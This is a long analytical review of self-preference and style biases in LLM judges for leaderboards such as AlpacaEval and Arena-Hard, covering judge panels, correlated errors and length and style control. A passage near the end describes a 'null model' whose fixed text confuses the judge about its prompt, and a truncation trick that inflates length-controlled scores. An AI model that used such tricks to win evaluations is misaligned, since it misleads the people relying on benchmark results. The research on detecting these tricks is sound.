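|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Same family | 93.2% | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unrelated | 95.2% | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Unrelated | 77.0% | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Unrelated | 70.5% | 65.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mixed | 96.5% | 91.5% | 89.5% |

Choosing a judge unrelated to the baseline doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Opus and Llama did much worse than GPT-4 Turbo because they often ordered pairs differently from the human voters. Noisier verdicts don't explain the gap, since both judges separated almost as many pairs as GPT-4 Turbo did. Gemini's advantage over GPT-4 Turbo in rho is small. With 20 models, misplacing a single model by five positions would lower rho by about as much.

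None of this tests whether the scores are too high or too low overall. If GPT-4 Turbo penalized every challenger equally, only the baseline's rank would change, because it depends on how many challengers score above 50%.

Li, Chiang and colleagues also looked for favouritism towards OpenAI's models. They compared the judge's ranking of each model with its rank in Chatbot Arena's category for hard prompts. A positive difference means the judge ranked the model higher than the voters did.

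| Model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Ensemble as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4-0314 (baseline) | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 0 | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | +1 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0314 | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 2.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | −1 | +3 |

They report average shifts of +0.6 for the GPT models and −0.8 for the Claude models under GPT-4 Turbo, compared with −0.4 and +0.4 under the ensemble. They seem to have divided the Claude totals by five, although the table has only four Claude models. Dividing by four gives −1.0 and +0.5. Either way, the shifts under GPT-4 Turbo are what we would expect if it favoured its own family, though shifts of one or two places could easily be noise.

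The ensemble balances these errors more than it reduces them. Counting errors in either direction, the nine models are seven places out of position in total under GPT-4 Turbo and eight under the ensemble, mostly because Claude 2.1 moves from one place too low to three places too high. The ensemble's better correlation over all 20 models must come from models outside these two families. The baseline is one place too high under both judges, which is unsurprising because GPT-4 Turbo supplies half of the ensemble's judgments.

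### Juries of smaller models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using several small models from different developers instead of one large judge. The jury consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At the time, it cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

Part of their evidence comes from questions with reference answers, where a judge only has to decide whether a model's answer matches the reference. They compared the accuracy each judge gave each model with the accuracy human annotators gave it. The jury's differences from the human figures had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the smallest of any method, and GPT-3.5's had the largest, at 6.1. On one of the two multi-step datasets, each jury member overrated its own answers more than any other judge did.

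On Arena-Hard, the jury averaged its members' scores on the five-step scale. Its ranking of nine models had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4 as the judge. Nine models form 36 pairs, so the jury agreed with the human ranking on the order of 32 pairs and GPT-4 agreed on 30. A difference of two pairs is weak evidence that a jury ranks models better.

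The GPT-4 judge ranked one GPT-4 variant second, while human voters ranked it fourth. This was presumably GPT-4-0314, the baseline, since the only other GPT-4 on the list is GPT-4 Turbo. The jury ranked GPT-4-0314 fifth, one place below its human ranking, whereas the GPT-4 judge had ranked it two places above.

The jury's scores were also much higher than those on Li, Chiang and colleagues' leaderboard, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and the baseline is the same. Mistral Medium, which is related to none of the jurors, scored 49.0% with the jury and 31.9% on the leaderboard, a difference of 0.72 in log-odds. Verga and colleagues generated most of the answers themselves, but using different answers from the same model seems unlikely to change its score that much.

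Weaker judges' verdicts are closer to guesses, which would move every score towards 50% and could explain Mistral Medium's rise. This can't explain why Claude 3 Sonnet rose past 50%, from 46.8% to 57.6%. All four challengers that beat the baseline (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Claude 3 Haiku) were jurors or came from a juror's family. The two Mistral models, the only ones from a family with no model on the jury, both scored below 50%. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but a jury can plausibly favour its members' model families even as it reduces the effect of the baseline model's preference for its own.

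### Correcting each judge towards the consensus

Every judge on a panel has to grade each new model, which multiplies the cost. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, instead used a panel once, to train a correction that they could then apply to a single judge. Ten models answered 500 Arena-Hard prompts and judged one another's answers as well as their own, producing 450,000 judgments.

The method works with Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by

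K × (actual result − expected result),

where the expected result depends on the difference between the two ratings and K sets the size of the step. Each judge produces its own set of ratings. Normally K is fixed. In UDA, a small neural network chooses K for each comparison and replaces the win or loss with a fraction. Its inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge itself wrote. Zhang and colleagues train the network to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' uncorrected ratings, without any human labels.

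Before the correction, some judges rated themselves higher than the other nine judges did on average, and others rated themselves lower. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower, and GLM-4-Flash, a small Chinese model, rated itself 90% higher. The size of these percentages is difficult to interpret because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink all the percentages without changing any prediction.

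On 100 new prompts with human labels, these deviations narrowed from between −21% and +56% to between −15% and +4%. The standard deviation of the judges' ratings of the same model fell from 194 to 71 points, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

Averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave an even higher correlation of 0.89. An evaluator who can run all ten judges therefore has little reason to use the correction, which is more useful to someone who has only one judge for new models.

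Zhang and colleagues then removed all the inputs based on the judge's own answer. The judges agreed slightly more than before, with a standard deviation of 66 points, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, below its starting value. They call this a "false consensus". Greater agreement between judges is therefore not evidence that a correction has worked. They also warn that if most judges share a bias, the method will pull the others towards that bias.

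### Panels whose members are also contestants

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how strongly current models favour their own answers when they are part of the panel grading them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight models favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

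An answer's rank is one plus the number of competitors above it, so moving up 1.22 positions means beating 1.22 more of the seven competitors, which raises its win rate by 17 percentage points. About two of those points arise because each outside judge ranks its own answer higher, which lowers the others. If one of these models were both the judge and the baseline in a medical benchmark, challengers might score about 15 points too low on average. Some of those 15 points may come from the model repeating its own mistakes when it judges, rather than from favouritism.

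*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that scientists make to AI agents, used three judges, two of which were also contestants. Its measure of self-preference is

(judge's score for itself − judge's average score for the others) − (the same difference according to the other judges).

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this came to +0.83, about twice the gap between the first and second models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three judges, but it was much less strict on its own answers. It also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

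Averaging the three judges' scores would reduce the effect of the +0.83 to 0.28, which is still about two-thirds of the gap between first and second place. *K-Bench* therefore recommends either keeping contestants off the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them. Where the pooled ranking and the neutral judge's ranking differ, it prefers the neutral judge's.

The mix of model families on a panel can affect the results even when no model judges its own text. In the four-family experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing the mix altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Some of those changes would occur with any change of judges. But the average lift from a related judge was 6.7 percentage points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in AlpacaEval 2.0's top ten.

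### Leaving out related judges

A stricter rule is to drop any judge from the same developer as the model it is grading. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, does this automatically. A judge's preference for its own developer's models then cannot raise their scores.

The rule made no difference in *CoEval*'s own data. The paper takes this as evidence that the variety of developers on its panel was already offsetting family preference. But the rule would also have made no difference if these judges had little family preference to begin with.

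The rule also has the side effect that different models face different panels. Suppose, using AlpacaEval scores from 2024, that Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large form a panel, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline but not as a judge. The panel's average for Mistral Large is 36.9%. Leaving out Mistral Large's own vote lowers this to 28.2%, a loss of 8.7 points that looks like strong self-preference.

However, Mistral Large judged every model generously. Without its vote, the June 2023 GPT-4 would lose 6.9 points and GPT-3.5 would lose 6.1, although neither is related to it, so only about 2 of the 8.7 points are specific to Mistral Large's own answers. Claude 3 Opus was a strict judge, but its vote lowered its own score by about 4 points less than it lowered the scores of the two OpenAI models. Without that vote, the OpenAI models would gain 6.9 and 6.1 points, while Opus would gain 2.1. Looking only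 at Opus's own gain would wrongly suggest that it was biased against itself.

*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, makes this adjustment properly. Its panel has judges from three developers. Eleven of the evaluated models are related to one of the judges and 14 are not. The benchmark uses the 14 unrelated models to measure how removing each judge changes an ordinary score, then checks whether the related models' scores fall further.

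Models with related judges did not lose materially more than expected when those judges were removed. The top model stayed first, and the new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.945 with the old one. One model moved five positions, but this was because the number of judges changed, not because of family ties. Meta's three models differed from the expected change by 0.007, 0.010 and 0.022, and the typical error of the estimate was 0.016.

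*AlienBench* (2026), a test of the originality of models' outputs, uses a simpler check. It compares each of four models' ranks with and without the judge from that model's provider, and finds no sign of self-preference. As the paper notes, this check misses any change in score too small to change a rank, so it could miss a bonus that a judge gives its provider's model.

Some evidence suggests that related models are not a problem for every purpose. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compared judges' votes for their own wrong answers with their votes for other models' wrong answers. Removing models related to the judge from the comparison made little difference to the measured self-preference, which would have risen if judges had strongly favoured related models' mistakes.

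If a benchmark uses a fixed baseline, the panel would have to exclude the model that wrote the baseline answers and any related models, as well as models related to the challenger. The first exclusion would apply to every challenger, because the baseline is in every comparison. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it would rule out all of OpenAI's models as judges.

### Errors that panel members share

The usual argument for panels is that different judges make different mistakes, which then cancel out. Several studies have found that they cancel much less than the number of judges suggests. The standard measure is the effective number of votes,

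n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, n_eff equals n. If ρ is 0.4, even an unlimited number of judges is worth only 1/0.4, or 2.5, independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. On a separate set of 1,000 pairwise comparisons, they were worth 2.0 independent votes.

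Taking only the best judge from each family didn't help, because errors were almost as strongly correlated across families as within them. The effective number fell slightly, to 1.9, because the best judges tended to make mistakes on the same hard items. Kohli also tried two other approaches: weighting the judges by accuracy, and using a statistical method to infer each judge's error rates. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

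The best single judge matched or beat Kohli's panel on every dataset. On the pairwise comparisons, it was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%. This contradicts Verga and colleagues less than it seems to, because their jury agreed best with human annotators on only two of their five question-answering datasets, and a single juror narrowly beat it on the other three. A panel mainly protects an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best, and finding that out takes human labels.

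Stronger judges don't solve the problem either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open models made the errors more varied, and a mixed panel of 11 judges was worth 3.8 independent votes. But on the same comparisons, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three strong judges.

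Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models was still worth only about two votes by this measure. They also found that careful selection helps. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy. The new panels made more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The removed models were among the six most accurate, but made much the same mistakes as the other members.

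These studies mostly used questions with an agreed answer, so the exact figures may not apply to open-ended prompts. They also don't measure bias towards the baseline, since two judges can make errors on the same prompts without favouring the same model overall. Errors that favour the challenger on some prompts and the baseline on others largely cancel when AlpacaEval averages over its 805 prompts, even with one judge, but adding prompts or judges doesn't cancel an error that always favours the baseline.

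Correlated errors matter for claims about small gains. If three judges grade 805 prompts, treating their 2,415 verdicts as independent makes a win rate look more precise than it is. In one set of 100-prompt samples, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a significant difference between two sets of answers 79% of the time when it counted every vote separately, but 52% of the time when it counted each prompt once.

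### When the baseline's author sits on the panel

How much a panel corrects the challenger's score depends on whether the other judges also overvalue the baseline. The following table illustrates this with a hypothetical challenger exactly as good as the baseline, so its score should be 50%. The baseline's author gives its own text a bonus of 0.4 in log-odds. In the last column, every judge, including the author, also overvalues the baseline's style by 0.2. The panel's score is the average of its members' win rates.

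| Judges | Only the author is biased | All judges also overvalue the baseline by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The author alone | 40.1% | 35.4% |
| The author and two others | 46.7% | 41.8% |
| The author and nine others | 49.0% | 44.1% |
| Any number of others, without the author | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Adding two judges removes two-thirds of the error caused by the author's preference for its own text. Removing the author as a judge eliminates all of that error and costs less than adding judges. Neither step reduces a bias that all the judges share. Eliminating the error from self-preference doesn't require the other judges' errors to be independent, and a single competent, neutral judge would be enough.

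A panel also dilutes the author's effect on the order of the challengers. If the author gives its relatives a bonus, each relative keeps about a third of it on a panel of three. The other two judges may also have relatives among the challengers, as Verga and colleagues' jurors did, and then the final order depends on whose relatives gain most.

Majority voting can help or hurt compared with averaging. With three judges, the author's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. If only the author is biased and the other two disagree on half of the prompts, as they would if they voted independently at random, the challenger wins 45.1% of the majority votes, which is worse than the 46.7% it gets from averaging. If they disagree on only a fifth of the prompts, it wins 48.0%. Correlation between the neutral judges makes a panel less informative in general, but it also makes it harder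 for a biased member to swing the result.

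## Length and style adjustments to leaderboard scores

Benchmark developers can also keep the judge's verdicts and adjust the scores afterwards. The most common adjustments are for length and formatting, because judges tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a preference for length favors the judge's own answers, because GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers are much longer than those of the proprietary models it competed with in early 2024.

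### The length-controlled win rate

The regression by Dubois and colleagues estimates what a challenger's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For challenger m, baseline b and instruction x, it sets the log-odds that the judge prefers the challenger at

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m,b × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is a difference in strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

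In the length term, φ measures how much length matters in contests between these two models. The term takes the challenger's length minus the baseline's, divides it by the standard deviation of that difference, and applies tanh to map the result to between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995, so padding an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's gains almost nothing.

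In the instruction term, γ_x measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ measures how strongly a model's results depend on that difficulty. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other terms separately for each challenger, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

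length-controlled win rate = 100 × E[σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)].

This estimate keeps the properties of an ordinary win rate, including a score of 50 for the baseline.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The last two columns show the change from concise to detailed in log-odds.

| Model | Win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed | Change in log-odds, raw | Change in log-odds, controlled |
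|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% | 1.80 | 0.39 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.72 | 0.01 |

In the first row, GPT-4 Turbo wrote both answers in every comparison and also judged them, so a preference for its own text can't explain why its win rate nearly tripled. The change of 1.80 is 4.5 times the bonus of 0.4 in the earlier worked examples, so an instruction about length can easily outweigh a moderate self-preference bias.

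The adjustment removed nearly all of the change for Mixtral but less than half of it for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4. Some of the remaining change may be deserved, since a detailed answer can contain useful information that a concise one lacks.

Length control also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could still be due to chance.

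### How much of the baseline's lead was length

GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers average 2,049 characters, and Claude 3 Opus's average 1,388. Length control moved many challengers by more than the gaps between them:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +0.51 |
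| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +0.58 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +0.84 |
| Snorkel's fine-tuned Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −0.22 |

The adjustment reduced Opus's deficit against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, from 0.90 to 0.39 in log-odds. If the regression is right, slightly more than half of GPT-4 Turbo's lead came from length. The remaining 0.39 is some mixture of better answers, other features of style and GPT-4 Turbo's preference for its own text.

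A judge that prefers long answers would also reward an unrelated baseline for writing them, so the advantage from length isn't strictly self-preference. But a baseline that writes long answers is more likely to be paired with a judge that prefers them when one model fills both roles. The same training may well have taught GPT-4 Turbo both to write long answers and to prefer them.

Unlike a constant bonus, a preference for length also changes the order of the challengers. Snorkel's model, a small Mistral model with additional training, was ahead of Opus before the length adjustment and more than ten points behind it afterwards. The adjustment moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places.

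The adjusted score still uses the baseline's length as its standard, which can change the ranking because φ differs between challengers. Suppose that at the baseline's length, challenger A has log-odds of −0.4 and challenger B has −0.5, and that φ is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. A leads with a win rate of 40.1% to B's 37.8%. If the standard were one standard deviation shorter, A would drop to 29.8% and B to 34.3%. B would suit a reader who wants short answers better, but the leaderboard ranks A first because the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, writes long ones.

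### What length control leaves in

Dubois and colleagues suggest that the same method could remove other biases, such as a preference for lists, by adding them to the regression as features. This can work for lists because some answers have more of them than others. But a feature for "the judge wrote this answer" would have the same value for the baseline in every comparison and would never apply to a competitor's answer. The regression couldn't separate its effect from the model term because, as explained earlier, comparisons with only one judge and one baseline can't be used to measure the bonus. If the judge gives its own text a constant bonus, the length-controlled win rate therefore still includes all of it.

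The instruction term doesn't solve this problem either. It estimates difficulty from the same judge's verdicts, so an instruction on which GPT-4 Turbo overrates its own answer looks the same as one on which the baseline is strong. Setting the length term to zero doesn't remove this error.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that controlling for length hardly changed their estimates of self-preference, so length may not fully explain the remaining bias. However, they warn that a judge could distort those estimates if it favors longer answers more than people do.

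### Predicting scores against another baseline

Once the regression has an estimate for every model, it can predict the win rate between any two of them. For challenger m and a new baseline k, the prediction is

100 × E[σ(θ_m − θ_k + (ψ_m − ψ_k)γ_x)].

This rough illustration leaves out the instruction term. Opus's log-odds against GPT-4 Turbo are −0.39 and Mistral Large's are −0.72, so with Opus as the baseline, Mistral Large would have log-odds of −0.33 and a win rate of about 42%.

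As shown earlier, a bonus that is the same against every challenger cancels out when one challenger's log-odds are subtracted from another's, so it would not affect the 42% prediction.

The bonus doesn't cancel in predictions that involve GPT-4 Turbo. With Opus as the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo's predicted win rate is 59.6%, which is 100 minus the 40.4% that Opus had when GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline. If the bonus were 0.4, the two models would be almost even without it.

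A bonus that depends on the challenger doesn't cancel either. In the earlier example, challenger A resembles the judge and faces a bonus of 0.1, while the slightly stronger challenger B faces 0.4. Their estimated log-odds against the judge's answers are −0.10 and −0.20. The regression would predict that A beats B 52.5% of the time, although the true figure is 45%. Choosing a different baseline can't correct this, because the prediction would still use the same two estimates.

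The method converts existing verdicts to a new scale without having the judge compare new pairs. The order of the models can change only if the method includes the instruction term, and even then only models that are close together are likely to swap. Real comparisons against another baseline could give a different order, because the bonus may vary and because judges' preferences aren't always transitive.

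### Style control on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard's adjustment covers formatting as well as length. It comes from Chatbot Arena, where Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it for human votes in August 2024. For answers A and B, the regression sets the log-odds that A wins at

β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4.

The β terms are the models' strengths. The z terms are differences in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the effect of one of these differences. The length difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which is then normalised. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each challenger, but here all the models share the same four style effects.

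Li, Chiang and colleagues tested the adjustment on Arena-Hard by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style:

| Instruction to Llama 3.1 70B | Average length (tokens) | Score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much formatting as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
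| Never use formatting | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Without style control, instructing Llama to give more detail moved it from below the baseline to above it. With style control, the detailed version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one. The same was true of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Style control may overcorrect for formatting. Asking Llama to use as much formatting as possible raised its raw score by only 0.4 points, but style control then subtracted ten points. Either the instruction made the answers worse in other ways, or the regression overestimated how much the judge had rewarded the formatting.

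Style control tends to lower recent challengers' scores on Arena-Hard, whereas most leading challengers on AlpacaEval write less than the baseline and gain from the length adjustment. Arena-Hard's baseline, GPT-4-0314, averages 423 tokens per answer, which is less than most recent challengers. A judge that prefers longer answers therefore favours those challengers, which could hide a preference for the baseline. In the test with different instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained the most from style control. Without special instructions, its answers average 323 tokens, and its score rose from 23.1 to 33.2. The versions of Llama and Gemini that were told never to use formatting also gained slightly, although their answers were longer than the baseline's.

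Style control raised Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation with a style-controlled version of Chatbot Arena's ranking from 94.9% to 98.6%. Some of that improvement is expected because adjusting two rankings for the same features should make them more alike. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models, so it doesn't show whether 53.5 or 39.8 is the fairer score for the detailed Llama.

### Missing overlap and deliberate manipulation

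Both regressions estimate the effect of length largely from differences between prompts. If a challenger wins more often on the prompts where it writes more, the regression treats the difference in win rate as an effect of length. But the challenger may write more where it has more correct information to give, or where the task calls for an explanation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better.

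The estimate also requires some overlap in length between the model's answers and the baseline's. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues point out that if a model's answers are always longer, the data can't show how good they would be at the baseline's length. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The tanh function makes the problem worse because it treats differences of two and three standard deviations as nearly the same, so the length term becomes almost constant and hard to separate from the model term. Overlap is missing entirely for the judge's preference for its own text, because AlpacaEval has no comparison in which another model wrote the baseline's answer.

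D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that missing overlap affected one of their own results. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on a stronger model's answers made its own answers 1,883 characters longer on average, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 7.0 points. The version that improved most on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, gained only 5.1 points on AlpacaEval.

Preference leakage is another possible explanation. The stronger model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's judge, so the judge may have favored the student model's outputs because they resembled its own. Length control wouldn't remove that advantage.

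A developer could also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues took answers by GPT-4 and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which reflected the poor quality of the shortened answers. Because every loss now coincided with a very short answer, the regression attributed the losses to length. Setting the length term to zero then raised the estimated win rate to 25.9%.

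The remedy penalizes large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. The penalty lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score, and barely changed the scores of ordinary models. An alternative method averages the challenger's win rate on prompts where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate on prompts where it wrote less. The same attack raised the score by 40.8 points under that method, compared with 8.5 points under the penalized regression.

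*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model" that achieved top scores by returning the same text for every instruction. Fixed texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of AlpacaEval's comparisons, but a text designed to confuse the judge about which parts of its prompt were the answers won 76.9%. Length control raised this to 86.5%, because the text was shorter than the baseline's answers. The best verified model at the time had a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%. A similar text scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard.

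In log-odds, length control added 0.65 to the null model's score, slightly more than the 0.51 it added to Opus's. The adjustment doesn't correct the judge's verdicts, so it raises the score of a short, meaningless text just as it raises the score of a short, good answer. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for its own text, whatever its size, also didn't prevent the baseline from losing to the null model. But the attack worked by interfering with how the judge read the prompt, so it provides little evidence about which answers the judge prefers when it reads them correctly.

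### Tone and correctness

Even a perfect correction for length and formatting would leave other features of style uncorrected. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic compare Arena-Hard answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict. Across the evaluated models, style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

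A judge's overall preference for an answer may raise the style mark it gives that answer, so the near-perfect correlation doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts.

A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their best-scoring model and altered them in one respect at a time, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
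|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that scored 40 would fall to about 35 if every answer contained an important error, but to about 15 if its answers were very short. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the error affected one statement in each answer, while sarcasm affected every sentence. Even so, few users would consider a curt but correct answer worse than a polite one with a serious mistake.

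GPT-4o mini had also written the compressed and sarcastic versions, under instructions not to change the facts. It therefore marked down its own text, which suggests that a judge's preferences about tone and length can easily outweigh any preference for its own writing.

Neither AlpacaEval's nor Arena-Hard's regression includes tone. If GPT-4 Turbo prefers its own usual tone, the baseline and any challenger with a similar tone keep that advantage after the adjustment.

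*Sentiment Control* (Arena, 2025) extended Chatbot Arena's style control to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds, as classified by a Gemini model. With this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The votes came from people, and the study is observational, so the cheerful answers may also have been better. Adding the same features to a judge-based leaderboard would be straightforward, but any list of style features is incomplete.

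### Whether a preference for length is a bias

Length control removes all of the judge's estimated preference for longer answers, although people also tend to prefer longer answers. When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted Chatbot Arena's human votes for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had a larger effect than any kind of formatting.

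More recent studies have measured how far model judges' preference for longer answers exceeds people's. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, reports a preference of 17.3% among model judges and 12.9% among human judges. By those figures, only about a quarter of the model judges' preference was excessive, so removing all of it would overcorrect if the aim is to predict human votes. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no excess. Their model judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association practically disappeared once the researchers accounted for human scores.

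The excess also depends on the judge. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about two points less than the annotators did. When the annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Length may therefore matter most between closely matched models, where a small shift can change their ranking. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that formatting could cause a similar problem, putting models at a disadvantage if their training text contained less of it.

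Because judges differ this much, an adjustment must be re-estimated whenever the judge changes. AlpacaEval's values of φ describe GPT-4 Turbo's preferences specifically.

### Answers of equal length from the start

An evaluator can also have the models write answers of equal length, rather than estimate what would happen if they did. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this with summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models each had to summarise every article in a tenth of its length. A program counted the words in each summary and sent it back for revision until it was within 10% of the target or the model had made 100 attempts.

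Four judges preferred the longer summary in 74% of the pairs they decided with the first drafts, and in 57% after the revisions. The average difference in length between the winning and losing summaries shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. A single extra word seems unlikely to have made a summary more attractive, so the remaining preference, and perhaps part of the original one, probably reflects something else about the models that tended to write more.

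This method avoids the problem of missing overlap, but it measures something slightly different. Before revision, only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's summaries were close enough to the target, compared with 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's, so revision took some models further from their natural output than others. For a chat benchmark, developers would also have to choose a suitable length for every prompt. They could have the baseline rewrite its answers to that length too, so that its usual length would no longer be the standard.

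Equal lengths also exposed a position bias. When the judges had to name a winner, they chose the same position regardless of which summary was in it in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. AlpacaEval's random ordering would make such verdicts random, which pulls a win rate towards 50%.

Zarei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b as both a summariser and a judge, and found no overall self-preference when they compared its verdicts with those of the other judges. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one model on short summaries, and without human ratings the study could not detect a preference shared by all four judges.

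## The same models compared against other baselines

Besides adjusting existing verdicts for length and style, researchers can collect new ones by having the judge compare the same stored answers with those of a different baseline. They have done this mainly to see how much a ranking depends on the baseline, but the results also bear on the unresolved question of whether GPT-4 Turbo favours other OpenAI models outright or just favours its own text less when the opposing answer looks similar. A new baseline would help only if the second explanation is right.

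### Twenty baselines with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge

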